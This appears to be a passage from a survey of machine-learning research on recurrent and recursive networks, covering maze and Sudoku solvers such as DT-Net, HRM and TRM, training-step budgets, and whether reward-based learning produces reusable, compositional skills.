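The larger mazes in these experiments differed from the training mazes only in size. None had loops, so only one route connected any two points, and the start always lay at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed these features one at a time in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested two maze networks, DT-Net from Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net from Anil and colleagues.

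Increasing the maze size alone did little to reduce accuracy. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, while PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 by 59 and less accurate on larger mazes. But when the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. These mazes were no larger than the ones in training, and more iterations did not help.

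Loops caused a much steeper fall, and the errors suggested that DT-Net was using *dead-end filling*, as FAR AI's maze network does. This method works on any maze without loops, but a square on a loop always has two open neighbours, so the method never fills it and the whole loop stays in the answer. DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Over 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

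DT-Net does not fully match dead-end filling, which can handle a start with several neighbours, as DT-Net often could not. Even so, the network had learned something close to a real algorithm, and that algorithm was right for every maze in its training set. Filling the dead ends and finding the shortest path give the same answers on those mazes, so training did not favour the second, more general method.

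More varied training improved one kind of generalisation at the expense of another, at least for the networks and amount of training that Knutson and colleagues tested. When they trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes with a very small chance of extra openings, accuracy across all the test mazes rose sharply. But the networks became worse at larger mazes, whereas DT-Net had solved much larger mazes when trained only on mazes without loops. The new networks' errors also no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

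They also found that PI-Net always settled on a single state, while DT-Net usually alternated between two. On at least 79% of mazes at each size, DT-Net alternated in this way while its answer stayed the same. A halting rule that waits for the internal state to stop changing would never stop DT-Net on these mazes, but a rule based on the output, as in Looped Actor, could.

### How many steps to allow in training

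In the maze experiments, the number of training iterations did not depend on the problem. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues, 2024) made the number of steps grow with the input. It used the differentiable neural computer (DNC), a recurrent network that can read from and write to a separate memory. In one task, the DNC received the edges of a graph one at a time and then a pair of points. It then had p steps without new input before it had to output the shortest path between the points. Earlier work had used p = 10 or p = 0. Shamshoum and colleagues compared fixed values of p with p = n, where n is the input size.

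On graphs larger than the training maximum of 75 edges, networks trained with p = n did better than those trained with a fixed number of steps. Only the largest fixed budget came close, and it needed about four times as much training computation. The networks also learned different kinds of procedure. The network trained with ten steps worked only with about 5 to 15 steps at test time, so it could not benefit from extra time. The network trained with p = n improved until about n steps, then kept the same answer however many more steps it ran.

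The right number of steps depends on the task. Ten were enough to look up an item in a stored list, which needs little computation. Networks whose number of steps grew with the square of the input size were hard to train, probably because gradients had to pass through very long sequences.

Even with p = n, some training runs produced networks that generalised badly, and these networks lacked the stable final answer. Shamshoum and colleagues trained them a little further, adding a random number of steps each time. Because the stopping point was unpredictable, the networks had to keep the answer ready, and they learned to do so. Adding a fixed number of steps equal to the random average made no difference, so the variation mattered more than the extra steps.

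Larger inputs also needed more memory, which caused a separate failure. A DNC finds information by comparing a key with every memory cell and dividing its attention among them. Suppose a matching cell gets a weight of 200 and every other cell a weight of 1. With 200 cells, the match receives 200/399 of the attention, or about half. With 1,000 cells, it receives 200/1,199, or 17%. Enlarging the memory from 200 cells to 1,000 reduced accuracy almost to zero, and sharpening the comparison with a single constant restored much of that accuracy. A similar change repaired the routes that faded on the 40-by-40 Sokoban board. In both cases the network had a usable procedure, but its strength suited only the sizes it had trained on.

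### Small recursive models

Interest in these networks grew in 2025, when two small ones did well on hard puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained HRM, the network with two modules and a halting head, from random parameters on about 1,000 examples per task. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million.

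The tests were Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus; Maze-Hard, which asks for shortest paths in 30-by-30 mazes; and two versions of the ARC grid puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these accuracies:

| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

(Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect Sudoku accuracy, but that network trained on a much larger set of puzzles.)

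Training compares HRM's answer with the solution after every segment, a method called *deep supervision*. Each segment continues from the previous state, but gradients do not pass between segments. The network therefore learns to improve an existing state, much as networks do with the random restarts of Bansal and colleagues. HRM uses its halting head only in training, to move on from puzzles it has solved. In the tests, it ran all 16 segments on every puzzle.

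Within a segment, Wang and colleagues saved memory by sending gradients through only the last update of each module. They justified this by assuming that the state z has reached a *fixed point*, where another update F leaves it unchanged. The exact gradient at such a point is

dz/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one. Their approximation drops the first factor. For a single number with the update z ← az + θ, the fixed point is θ/(1 − a). The true gradient is 1/(1 − a), and the approximation gives 1. With a at 0.5 it is too small by a factor of 2, and with a at 0.9 by a factor of 10. With many numbers instead of one, the direction can be wrong too.

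Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM makes only four updates before the ones that carry gradients, and that its state is still changing noticeably at that point. TRM avoids the assumption. It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a working state z, and uses one two-layer network for everything:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

TRM runs this sequence of seven updates three times before each comparison with the solution, and gradients pass through all seven updates of the last round. When gradients passed through only the last updates, as in HRM, TRM's Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, the largest drop from any change in the published comparison. Using fewer rounds and fewer updates per round lowered accuracy to 73.7%, and separate networks for z and y lowered it to 82.4%.

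The ARC Prize Foundation had already examined which parts of HRM were responsible for its ARC score. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that, in this analysis, repeated supervised segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-module design raised it only from 35.7% to 39%. Rodrigues and Kang later reached a similar conclusion on Sudoku, where an ordinary transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Much of HRM's success therefore comes from applying the same weights repeatedly, with little contribution from its hierarchy.

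### Settling on a wrong answer

HRM can solve very hard Sudokus but fail on one with a single empty square. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, January 2026) reports this result from a test of whether HRM's state reaches a fixed point. On hard puzzles like those in training, HRM kept a correct answer once it had one. When only one row or one square was missing, its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it never found the solution.

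They attribute this to the training puzzles, which were all extremely hard. The network saw almost no states close to a solution until late in training, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. When they added an easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

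A second problem remained because the network's state could settle on a fixed point that was not a solution. On some hard puzzles, this meant the error never reached zero. On many others, the error fell quickly to a fairly low level, stayed there for several segments, and then dropped to zero at once. In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a correct and an incorrect fixed point and started the network from many states around them. It generally moved towards the closer one. The incorrect grid had few repeated digits, but small changes towards the solution at first created more, so it resembled a local minimum in the number of rule violations.

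HRM is therefore path dependent on such puzzles, meaning that its answer depends on where the computation starts. Its standard starting state is always the same, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the network instead. They relabelled the digits to create nine equivalent versions of each puzzle, translated the answers back and took a majority vote. They also took votes across ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. They counted only answers from runs in which the halting head signalled that the answer was finished.

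| Change to HRM | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 55.0% |
| easier copies of puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| vote among saved copies of the network | 64.2% |
| vote among relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| both votes | 85.4% |
| both votes and easier copies | 96.9% |

Only training on the easier copies changes what a network learns. Voting gives the system more chances to avoid the incorrect fixed points but does not remove them. It works well for Sudoku, where puzzles are simple to relabel, but other problems may not have equivalent versions that are as easy to produce.

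Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning, because it settles at the first fixed point it reaches and does better with repeated attempts. Their evidence supports this account of the fixed points better than it supports the word "guessing". Many ordinary algorithms also improve a candidate solution step by step, get stuck, and do better with several starts, but their steps are not guesses. HRM lacks a way to detect that it is stuck and try something else.

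In September 2026, Rodrigues and Kang described HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement". On Sudoku, all the recurrent networks they tested made fewer errors with each of the 16 steps, while networks that did not repeatedly update an answer showed no improvement. Freezing HRM's high-level state after the first step lowered the share of correct squares by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later did less harm. Giving the network a later state at an earlier step helped slightly. On mazes, by contrast, the path was largely in place after the first update.

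The studies agree that extra segments help on average and that the two-module structure isn't the main reason. They differ over whether HRM approaches an answer gradually. Rodrigues and Kang rely mainly on averages over hundreds of puzzles, which can hide sudden jumps. If 16 puzzles start with ten wrong squares each, and one puzzle becomes entirely correct after each segment, the average number of errors falls in a straight line from 10 to 0, although no single puzzle improves gradually. Ren and Liu's own data showed smooth averages but abrupt changes in individual puzzles. The September results are therefore compatible with the January ones, and do not test the claim about wrong fixed points.

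Rodrigues and Kang warn that a network may not use the information that probes can read from its state. Simple probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules in HRM's state with about 88% accuracy, but deleting the directions that the probes used affected the answers no more than deleting random ones. In the DRC, by contrast, adding the probes' directions changed the route. No comparable account yet exists of how HRM produces its answers.

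### Conditions for a procedure that keeps working

Shared weights allow a network to run for longer than it did in training, and every network here that benefited from extra passes has them. The maze and prefix-sum results are equally strong evidence for continued access to the input, since networks without it failed on the largest problems. HRM has both and trains on states from up to 16 segments, yet it still settles on wrong answers, so these conditions don't ensure a good end state. Training has to include states close to the solution, and the usual loss doesn't prevent other stable states from forming. Several successors address this directly. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), one trains a network so that its fixed points are solutions, and another forces it to converge to a stable state.

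The DRC from the Sokoban experiments meets several of these conditions, some perhaps unintentionally. It uses the same weights and receives the board as input at every tick. Its state also carries over from move to move, so each set of three ticks in training starts from a plan at a different stage of completion. This resembles training from random intermediate states, and may help explain why idle steps improved its play even though it was not trained with them. Its end state is only roughly stable, since very long waits slightly reduced its success.

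The IRU of Ghugare and colleagues always makes the same number of passes, so it succeeded on longer tasks by making more moves, without more computation for each one. This differs from running a single calculation for longer, and the experiments with mazes and bit strings provide no evidence about success of this kind.

### Larger problems and different problems

The Sudoku results for HRM and TRM are not evidence of generalisation to larger problems, because the test puzzles had the same 9-by-9 grid as the training puzzles and, as Ren and Liu note, were equally difficult. Extra segments improved accuracy on the kind of problem the network was trained on.

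The larger mazes and longer strings test horizon generalisation, and the best networks passed by a wide margin. But these problems grow in an especially convenient way, because a 512-bit string needs the same update as a 32-bit string, applied more times, and a large maze without loops needs the same rule for dead ends as a small one. Convolution already applies one rule at every position, so the network mainly has to learn a rule that remains stable when repeated.

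Puzzles that grow in less convenient ways are harder, at least for networks that write out one move at a time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on optimal solutions to four puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. (The title's "recurrent" refers to the puzzles; the transformers are not recurrent in the sense used here.) The best network, which was pretrained on text, solved 81% of the larger problems in Block World, a puzzle about restacking blocks. No network solved any of the larger Tower of Hanoi problems or a River Crossing puzzle of any size.

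Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If each move is wrong with probability ε, a solution of L moves succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)ᴸ

If ε is 1%, a nine-move Block World solution succeeds 91% of the time. The Tower of Hanoi needs 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N discs, so eight discs take 255 moves and succeed about 8% of the time. A network that revises its whole answer can correct earlier errors, so they need not accumulate in this way. The maze network did this when it recovered from a state of zeros. However, the transformers failed even with two discs, which take three moves, so accumulated errors cannot fully explain their failure. They had seen very few examples of the puzzle, and Mannem and colleagues argue that solving it depends on breaking the problem into smaller copies of itself.

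Longer bit strings and larger mazes also reveal little about compositional generalisation, because they do not require a new combination of skills. The second version of ARC is a better test of it. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes its tasks as composing several transformations, and those in the first version as simpler. TRM solved 45% of the first version and 8% of the second. These scores alone cannot show whether the drop came from difficulty in combining rules or from individual rules that are harder to infer.

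## Why might learning from reward fail to produce steps that recombine?

A network can solve a very large maze by repeating a rule that it learned on small ones. Combining skills in a new way is a different ability, because each skill then has to work alongside others that never accompanied it in training. The main doubt about learning from reward is that it may not produce such skills. As an argument, it has four premises:

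1. Solving unfamiliar problems requires steps that work the same way whatever comes before and after them.
2. A reward at the end depends only on how the whole sequence turned out.
3. On any finite set of training tasks, many policies without such steps earn the same reward as policies that have them.
4. Nothing in the reward itself favours the policies with reusable steps.

If all four are true, a network can earn full reward in training without learning any step that it can recombine. The reward would then be unable to favour reusable steps, but the network's architecture, the choice of training tasks or gradient descent itself still might.

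Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) point out in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that feedback on a final answer applies to the whole response, while a model makes many separate decisions to produce it. Several chains of steps may lead to an accepted answer, so a model can keep earning reward while relying on incorrect steps. The paper is about language models, but this point applies to any agent that acts in sequence.

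### Roots in cognitive science

The requirement for reusable steps is older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*: anyone who can have one thought can also have related ones. For example, someone who understands that the box is behind the player can also understand that the player is behind the box. Their explanation was that mental representations have parts that the mind can rearrange. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, though a neural network might implement it.

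Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested whether a trained network can become systematic. They used SCAN, a set of miniature commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In one test, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training, but sees other verbs in many combinations. It then has to translate new commands that combine "jump" with familiar words. According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), recurrent networks scored 100% when the test commands were a random sample and 12.5% when they required new combinations with "jump".

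*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed to test, and that networks that do well on it may do badly when translating actions back into commands. Systematicity is a matter of degree. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks handled new combinations better than recurrent networks did, but that the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

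All these networks learned from correct translations rather than rewards, so their failures cannot be due to how little information a reward carries. The doubt about whether learned steps will recombine therefore applies to supervised learning too, though learning from reward adds further difficulties.

### Finding a sequence and carrying it out

An agent may fail on a long task because it never finds a successful sequence of actions, or because it makes mistakes while carrying one out. Neither failure shows that the agent lacks reusable steps.

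Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with four choices, and only one sequence succeeds. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it received a reward after each correct step, it could learn the steps one at a time, in about four tries each, or 40 in all. Most tasks fall between these extremes. A Sokoban level, for example, usually has many solutions, and the agent earns a point for each box it puts on a target.

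Execution is a different calculation. As in the Tower of Hanoi, errors accumulate when an agent cannot recover from them. The table gives the chance of completing a task without a mistake:

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

An agent could overcome both difficulties by memorising the moves for each level. Rewards for each step might help it quickly find the right ten moves for one level, and practice might make those moves almost perfectly reliable. A table with a separate list of moves for each of a thousand levels would earn full reward on all of them but would be useless on a new level.

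Reusable steps would make the search much easier. If the ten moves consist of two familiar five-move skills, and the agent has four such skills to choose from, it has only 16 combinations to try. But the agent first has to learn those skills from another task it can already solve.

One result shows why these difficulties are worth separating. *TIER* (2026) reports that a language model trained with a simple outcome reward solved 94.38% of one-step tool-use tasks but only 1.25% of two-step tasks. If each step had been as reliable as in the one-step tasks, the model would have solved about 89% of the two-step tasks, so accumulated errors explain very little of the drop.

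Rewards for individual steps can help with long sequences. In *RoboStep* (2026), robot policies trained with such rewards completed chains of 30 small steps, which consisted of the same subtask repeated ten times. A version without these rewards failed on every chain longer than one subtask. But that version also had no bonuses for moving on to the next step and no input giving the current step's number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards. A policy that receives the step number could also learn each repetition separately, so success on the chain is weak evidence that the policy learned the subtask once and reused it.

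### Credit assignment

When an agent succeeds after 30 moves, the *credit assignment* problem is to work out which of them helped. A basic policy-gradient update makes all 30 moves more likely, including any pointless ones. Over many attempts, the pointless moves also appear in failures, so the updates to them tend to cancel out, but this takes a lot of experience. A value function speeds this up by estimating the expected return from each position. If the estimate drops from 4 points to 1 after a push, that push was probably a mistake, whatever happened later.

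A reward at the end therefore does provide information about individual steps, at least on average. Barzilai and colleagues show exactly what information it provides. For a given choice at a given step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

ρ = P(success | the agent makes this choice) / P(success | it makes another choice)

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The ratio depends on what the agent does in the rest of the sequence, so training can make a good step less likely when the steps around it are poor.

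For example, suppose a task has two steps, and at each one the agent can use a general method or a shortcut. Using the general method twice always succeeds. Using the shortcut twice succeeds on 80% of the training tasks, because the errors often cancel, and mixing the two always fails. If the agent currently uses the general method with probability q at each step, the ratio for the general method is

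ρ = q / (0.8 × (1 − q))

Training favours the general method when q is 0.5 (ρ = 1.25) but favours the shortcut when q is 0.3 (ρ ≈ 0.54), even though the shortcut earns less reward in the end. If the shortcut worked on every training task, the ratio would be q/(1 − q), and training would strengthen whichever method the agent used more often at the start.

This supports the claim that reward alone doesn't favour general steps. More accurate credit assignment would not solve the problem, because it would still rightly credit a shortcut that works on the training tasks.

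Barzilai and colleagues also prove that if the correct choice has a large enough advantage at each step, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. However, their model assumes that the agent already has the steps, that their content never changes, and that every sequence has the same length. The agent also learns its choice for each position separately. The theorem therefore explains how reward can put existing steps in order, but not how a network acquires steps that it can use anywhere. Such steps may come from pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models learn through reward to combine skills they already have, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports new solutions from a network pretrained only on chains of symbol rewrites.

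Training can also damage steps an agent has already learned. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) trained agents to make three decisions in order, A, B and C, and then changed the task so that the last one had to be D. An ideal learner would keep A and B. Agents that used PPO seemed to unlearn them and then relearn them. An agent with a separate value estimate for each action, updated one step at a time, adapted 13.9 times faster than PPO.

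The researchers trace this to how the updates depend on each other. A policy's action probabilities must add up to one, so changing one changes the others, and methods that use the return from several steps apply the same error to all those steps. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action still adapted more slowly, so separate weights alone do not explain the difference. The tasks are tiny, but they show a second way that learning from whole sequences can hinder reuse.

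### Do trained networks reuse what they know?

A policy can earn full reward without reusable steps, since a large enough table of memorised moves would do so. It is harder to tell whether training leads real networks to such solutions. The maze network that filled dead ends, for example, did learn a reusable rule, but the rule solves a narrower problem than finding the shortest path.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether networks reuse the same weights when they repeat an operation. They trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping the last two digits of each sum. A single addition routine would have been enough for both. They then froze the weights and searched for the ones that each sum needed. When they removed the weights that an LSTM needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum but stayed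 at 100% on the second, so the network had learned addition separately for each pair.

They found something similar in SCAN. They first trained networks on a random sample that included all kinds of command, and these networks could solve the whole task. They then kept only the weights needed for the commands in a restricted training set. That set contained enough information to work out every rule, but the pruned networks did poorly on the combinations it left out. Pruning had removed almost half of the weights that an LSTM's output layer used for JUMP. The network had been using special weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

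The results show that gradient descent has no strong general tendency to reuse a routine, even when one routine would be enough. But these networks also trained on correct answers, so the results do not establish what training on reward would produce.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning offers a more direct test. It divides behaviour into *options*, skills that last several steps, each with its own policy and its own rule for stopping. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of these methods by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), points out that an optimal policy can always consist of single actions. Options may help an agent learn faster, but they cannot raise the highest reward it could eventually reach. When a method called option-critic learns options from the task's reward alone, often either each option shrinks to a single action or one option takes over the whole task.

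To prevent options from shrinking, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a penalty η each time the agent switches options. An option that lasts d steps then has an average penalty of η/d per step. If η is 0.1, that is 0.1 for a one-step option and 0.01 for a ten-step one. The penalty is needed because the task's reward contains no preference for longer options. But it favours only length, so an option that lasts for the whole task has the lowest penalty, even though it may be useless in any other task.

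Still, training sometimes produces more reuse than the reward requires. Klissarov and colleagues describe several experiments in which agents with options learned this way adapted better to a new goal or starting position than agents without them.

### Joining pieces of experience

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested whether agents without any language prior can join pieces of behaviour that they learned separately, which researchers call *stitching*. They compared two ways of learning the value Q of an action:

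Monte Carlo: Q(s, a) ← G

temporal difference: Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

A Monte Carlo method updates its value estimates using the return that actually followed, while a temporal-difference method uses its estimate of the value of the next state and action. Suppose an agent has travelled from home to the station and, on other days, from the station to the airport. No trip from home reached the airport, so a Monte Carlo method has no return linking the two. A temporal-difference method can learn that the station has a high value for reaching the airport and pass that value back to home. Many researchers therefore expected only temporal-difference methods to stitch, meaning to combine parts of separate trips into a new one.

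The experiments used the same Boxpick tasks on which Ghugare and colleagues later tested recurrent networks. The exact version involved a move to the diagonally opposite quarter, and the general version had more boxes to move than in training. There were no walls, and the agent could pick up any box again, so it could not get stuck as it can in Sokoban.

The table compares performance in the test with performance in training:

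| Method | One box to the diagonal quarter | Four boxes to the diagonal quarter | Three boxes to move, after training with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, temporal difference | nearly perfect | 0% in the test | almost no drop |
| DQN, Monte Carlo | – | – | poor overall |
| C-learning, temporal difference | – | – | small drop |
| C-learning, Monte Carlo | large drop | no real success | small drop |
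| Contrastive learning, Monte Carlo | large drop | no real success | small drop |

DQN learned from a reward of 1, given when all boxes were on their targets. C-learning and contrastive learning learn which actions tend to lead to which goals. They use no reward, so their results are weaker evidence about learning from reward.

The temporal-difference DQN joined two separately learned moves when there was one box. Monte Carlo methods could also solve new tasks if those tasks passed only through situations familiar from training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the Monte Carlo DQN did badly because it explored poorly, in which case its result is not a failure of stitching.

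The failure with four boxes is the most informative result. The agent should have moved all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter and then on to their destination, but it sometimes carried one box ahead and left others behind, which produced arrangements it had never seen. If the four boxes can be anywhere in the three quarters along the route, 11,556 of the 17,550 possible arrangements have boxes in both the starting quarter and the final one. Training on neighbouring quarters gives an agent little reason to produce any of these arrangements, and they are impossible with only one box.

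Bortkiewicz and colleagues warn that this test mixes the ability to stitch with the ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs. But the two are hard to separate for reusable steps, because new combinations of steps often lead to new intermediate situations, and a step that works only in familiar ones is of limited use. Carrying a box into the next quarter is the same task wherever the other boxes are, but the agent's way of doing it apparently depended on their positions.

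But the successes suggest that the argument's opening premise is too strong. Ordinary networks with no separate modules solved some unfamiliar tasks. They needed steps that worked in the contexts those tasks produced, not in every context.

### Learners with composition built in

If training doesn't reliably produce reusable steps, designers can supply a structure that requires them. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (Chang, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that assembles its own sequence of modules. In one task, the learner received an arithmetic expression with numbers written in one of five languages and might have to give the last digit of the answer in another.

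It had two kinds of module, all with random initial weights:

- a *reducer* replaces three neighbouring symbols with one, so that 3 + 4 × 7 can become 3 + 8 (the last digit of 28);
- a *translator* applies the same change to every symbol in the expression.

A separate network, the controller, chose which module to apply, where to apply it and when to stop. The controller learned by PPO from a reward at the end and a small penalty for each step. The modules learned from the correct answers by gradient descent, so the system as a whole did not learn from reward alone. Only the controller's input specified which language the answer should be in, which forced the modules to learn operations useful in many tasks.

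The learner trained on 46,200 expressions of two to five terms, covering 20 of the 25 possible language pairs. It solved ten-term expressions in the remaining five pairs far better than an ordinary recurrent network, which failed even with ten times as much data. On 100-term expressions, it was right about 60% of the time. Each of these needs 99 reductions, so if errors were independent and never cancelled, each reduction would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

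The designers expected each module to translate between a particular pair of languages, but the modules tended to specialise by output language instead. The designers still chose to use modules, to show a reducer three symbols at a time and to progress from short expressions to long ones in training. They say that discovering the parts of a problem without a curriculum or such constraints remains a major challenge.

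In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) supplied more of the structure. Their agent, AlphaNPI, learns a library of programs, such as one that moves a pointer back to the start of a list. For each program, the designers provide a test of success and specify which other programs it may call. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the program passes its test and 0 otherwise. It has to discover the sequence of actions itself. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, so it is not model-free.

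When one program calls another, AlphaNPI resets the recurrent memory to zero, then restores the caller's memory when the called program finishes. The called program can therefore depend on earlier steps only through their effect on the environment. This builds in almost exactly the property that the compositionality argument requires.

The agent learned bubble sort, a simple sorting method, on short lists. One version repeated its steps in a loop, and another was *recursive*, meaning its programs could call themselves on smaller parts of the list.

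| List length | Loop, with search | Recursive, with search | Recursive, network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 60 | 95% | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 40% | 100% | 10% |

The hierarchy of programs made a large difference. Without it, an agent trained on lists of up to four items sorted only 42% of four-item lists and 1% of six-item lists, even with search.

AlphaNPI also learned the Tower of Hanoi with two discs and then, even without search, solved it with 12, which takes at least 4,095 moves. Its program for moving a tower could call itself to move the smaller tower on top, so AlphaNPI had to learn only one short pattern. Mannem and colleagues' transformers, which had to write out every move, solved none of the larger versions.

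According to Pierrot and colleagues, earlier attempts to train similar networks with a policy-gradient method failed on simple recursive programs, even with a curriculum. A suitable architecture may therefore allow a reusable solution without making it easy to find. Credit assignment is also much easier once AlphaNPI has the hierarchy and a test for every program, because each reward covers only one short program.

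### What else could favour reusable steps?

Designers can also encourage reuse without writing out the parts of a solution.

**Shared weights** build in some reuse, across squares in a convolution and across ticks in a recurrent network, but a network may still learn the same operation more than once. The LSTM that learned addition twice used the same weights at every time step, yet it kept separate routines even when it received only one pair of numbers at a time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To reuse one adder, the network would have to convert both pairs into the same internal form and then send the results to different outputs, and learning another adder by gradient descent may be easier.

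**Limited capacity** could make reuse more likely by leaving no room for duplicates. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. After each task, they froze the weights it used. The network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Yet Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a larger value network narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of learning. A smaller network may have less room for a good general solution, so limiting capacity is not a reliable way to encourage reuse.

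Capacity relative to the number of tasks probably matters more. The 900,000 Sokoban training levels have a typical solution of 30 moves, so their solutions contain about 27 million moves in total. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters, or one for every 21 moves. It could hardly have memorised every solution separately, but it may still have learned rules that work only for certain groups of levels.

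**Varied tasks** make reusable steps more likely without building them in. Suppose ten skills can form 1,000 three-step tasks. A network that solves each task separately needs 1,000 solutions, while one that recombines its steps needs only the ten skills and a way of choosing among them. Each skill occurs in 271 of the tasks, so a shared version also gets far more practice than a version used in just one. Gradient descent therefore favours sharing a skill even though the reward does not, but only if the network has already begun to share it. The tasks also have to vary in the right ways. When Knutson and colleagues added loops to their training mazes, the networks did better on mazes with loops but worse on larger mazes.

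AlphaNPI's **curriculum** teaches the programs in an order that follows from the designers' hierarchy, so the designers have already chosen the steps. A curriculum that only includes easier versions of the same task leaves that choice to the network. It still helps with credit assignment, because when a task takes one step, rewarding the outcome also rewards the step.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can be decisive. In its task, a small transformer receives two separate chains of n points and a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point of that chain, and can write down other points before it answers. The reward depends only on the answer. The transformer can earn nearly full reward by moving forward one point at a time, or by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it happens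 to reach the end.

If some training examples start close to the end, policy-gradient training finds the direct method, which then works from any starting point, in a time that grows with n². If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step the network moves forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps at random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From two steps away, it gives the right answer 82% of the time. Reducing the jumps from 20% to 19% of steps raises this to 82.8%, a difference large enough to learn from. From 30 steps away, the same improvement raises its success only from 50.06% to 50.09%.

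The proof assumes part of its result, because earlier points have no effect on the network's next choice and the network starts with a slight preference for moving forward. But Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments without these simplifications, starting from small random weights. They also tested a network pretrained on worked solutions to simpler arithmetic problems. After training with reward on hard problems alone, it solved 43% of hard test problems, compared with 85% when training included easier ones.

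In the arithmetic experiments, networks trained only on very simple problems also failed on hard ones. The easy problems let the networks learn a useful step, but they still needed longer problems to practise using it repeatedly.

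## What does pretraining supply, and must it be language?

Language models are a useful comparison for networks that learn from reward alone, because they begin reward training with a great deal already learned. Pretraining could help them in at least three ways. It could supply skills that reward training can select and combine, a medium to think in (such as written text that holds intermediate results), or enough early success for reward to reinforce. A network can have one of these without the others; for example, it might have every skill a task requires and still never produce a complete solution.

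### Does reward add anything to a pretrained model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after training with reward for correct answers. Their measure was *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

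pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reward did better than the base models, which are the same models before reward training. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

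For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

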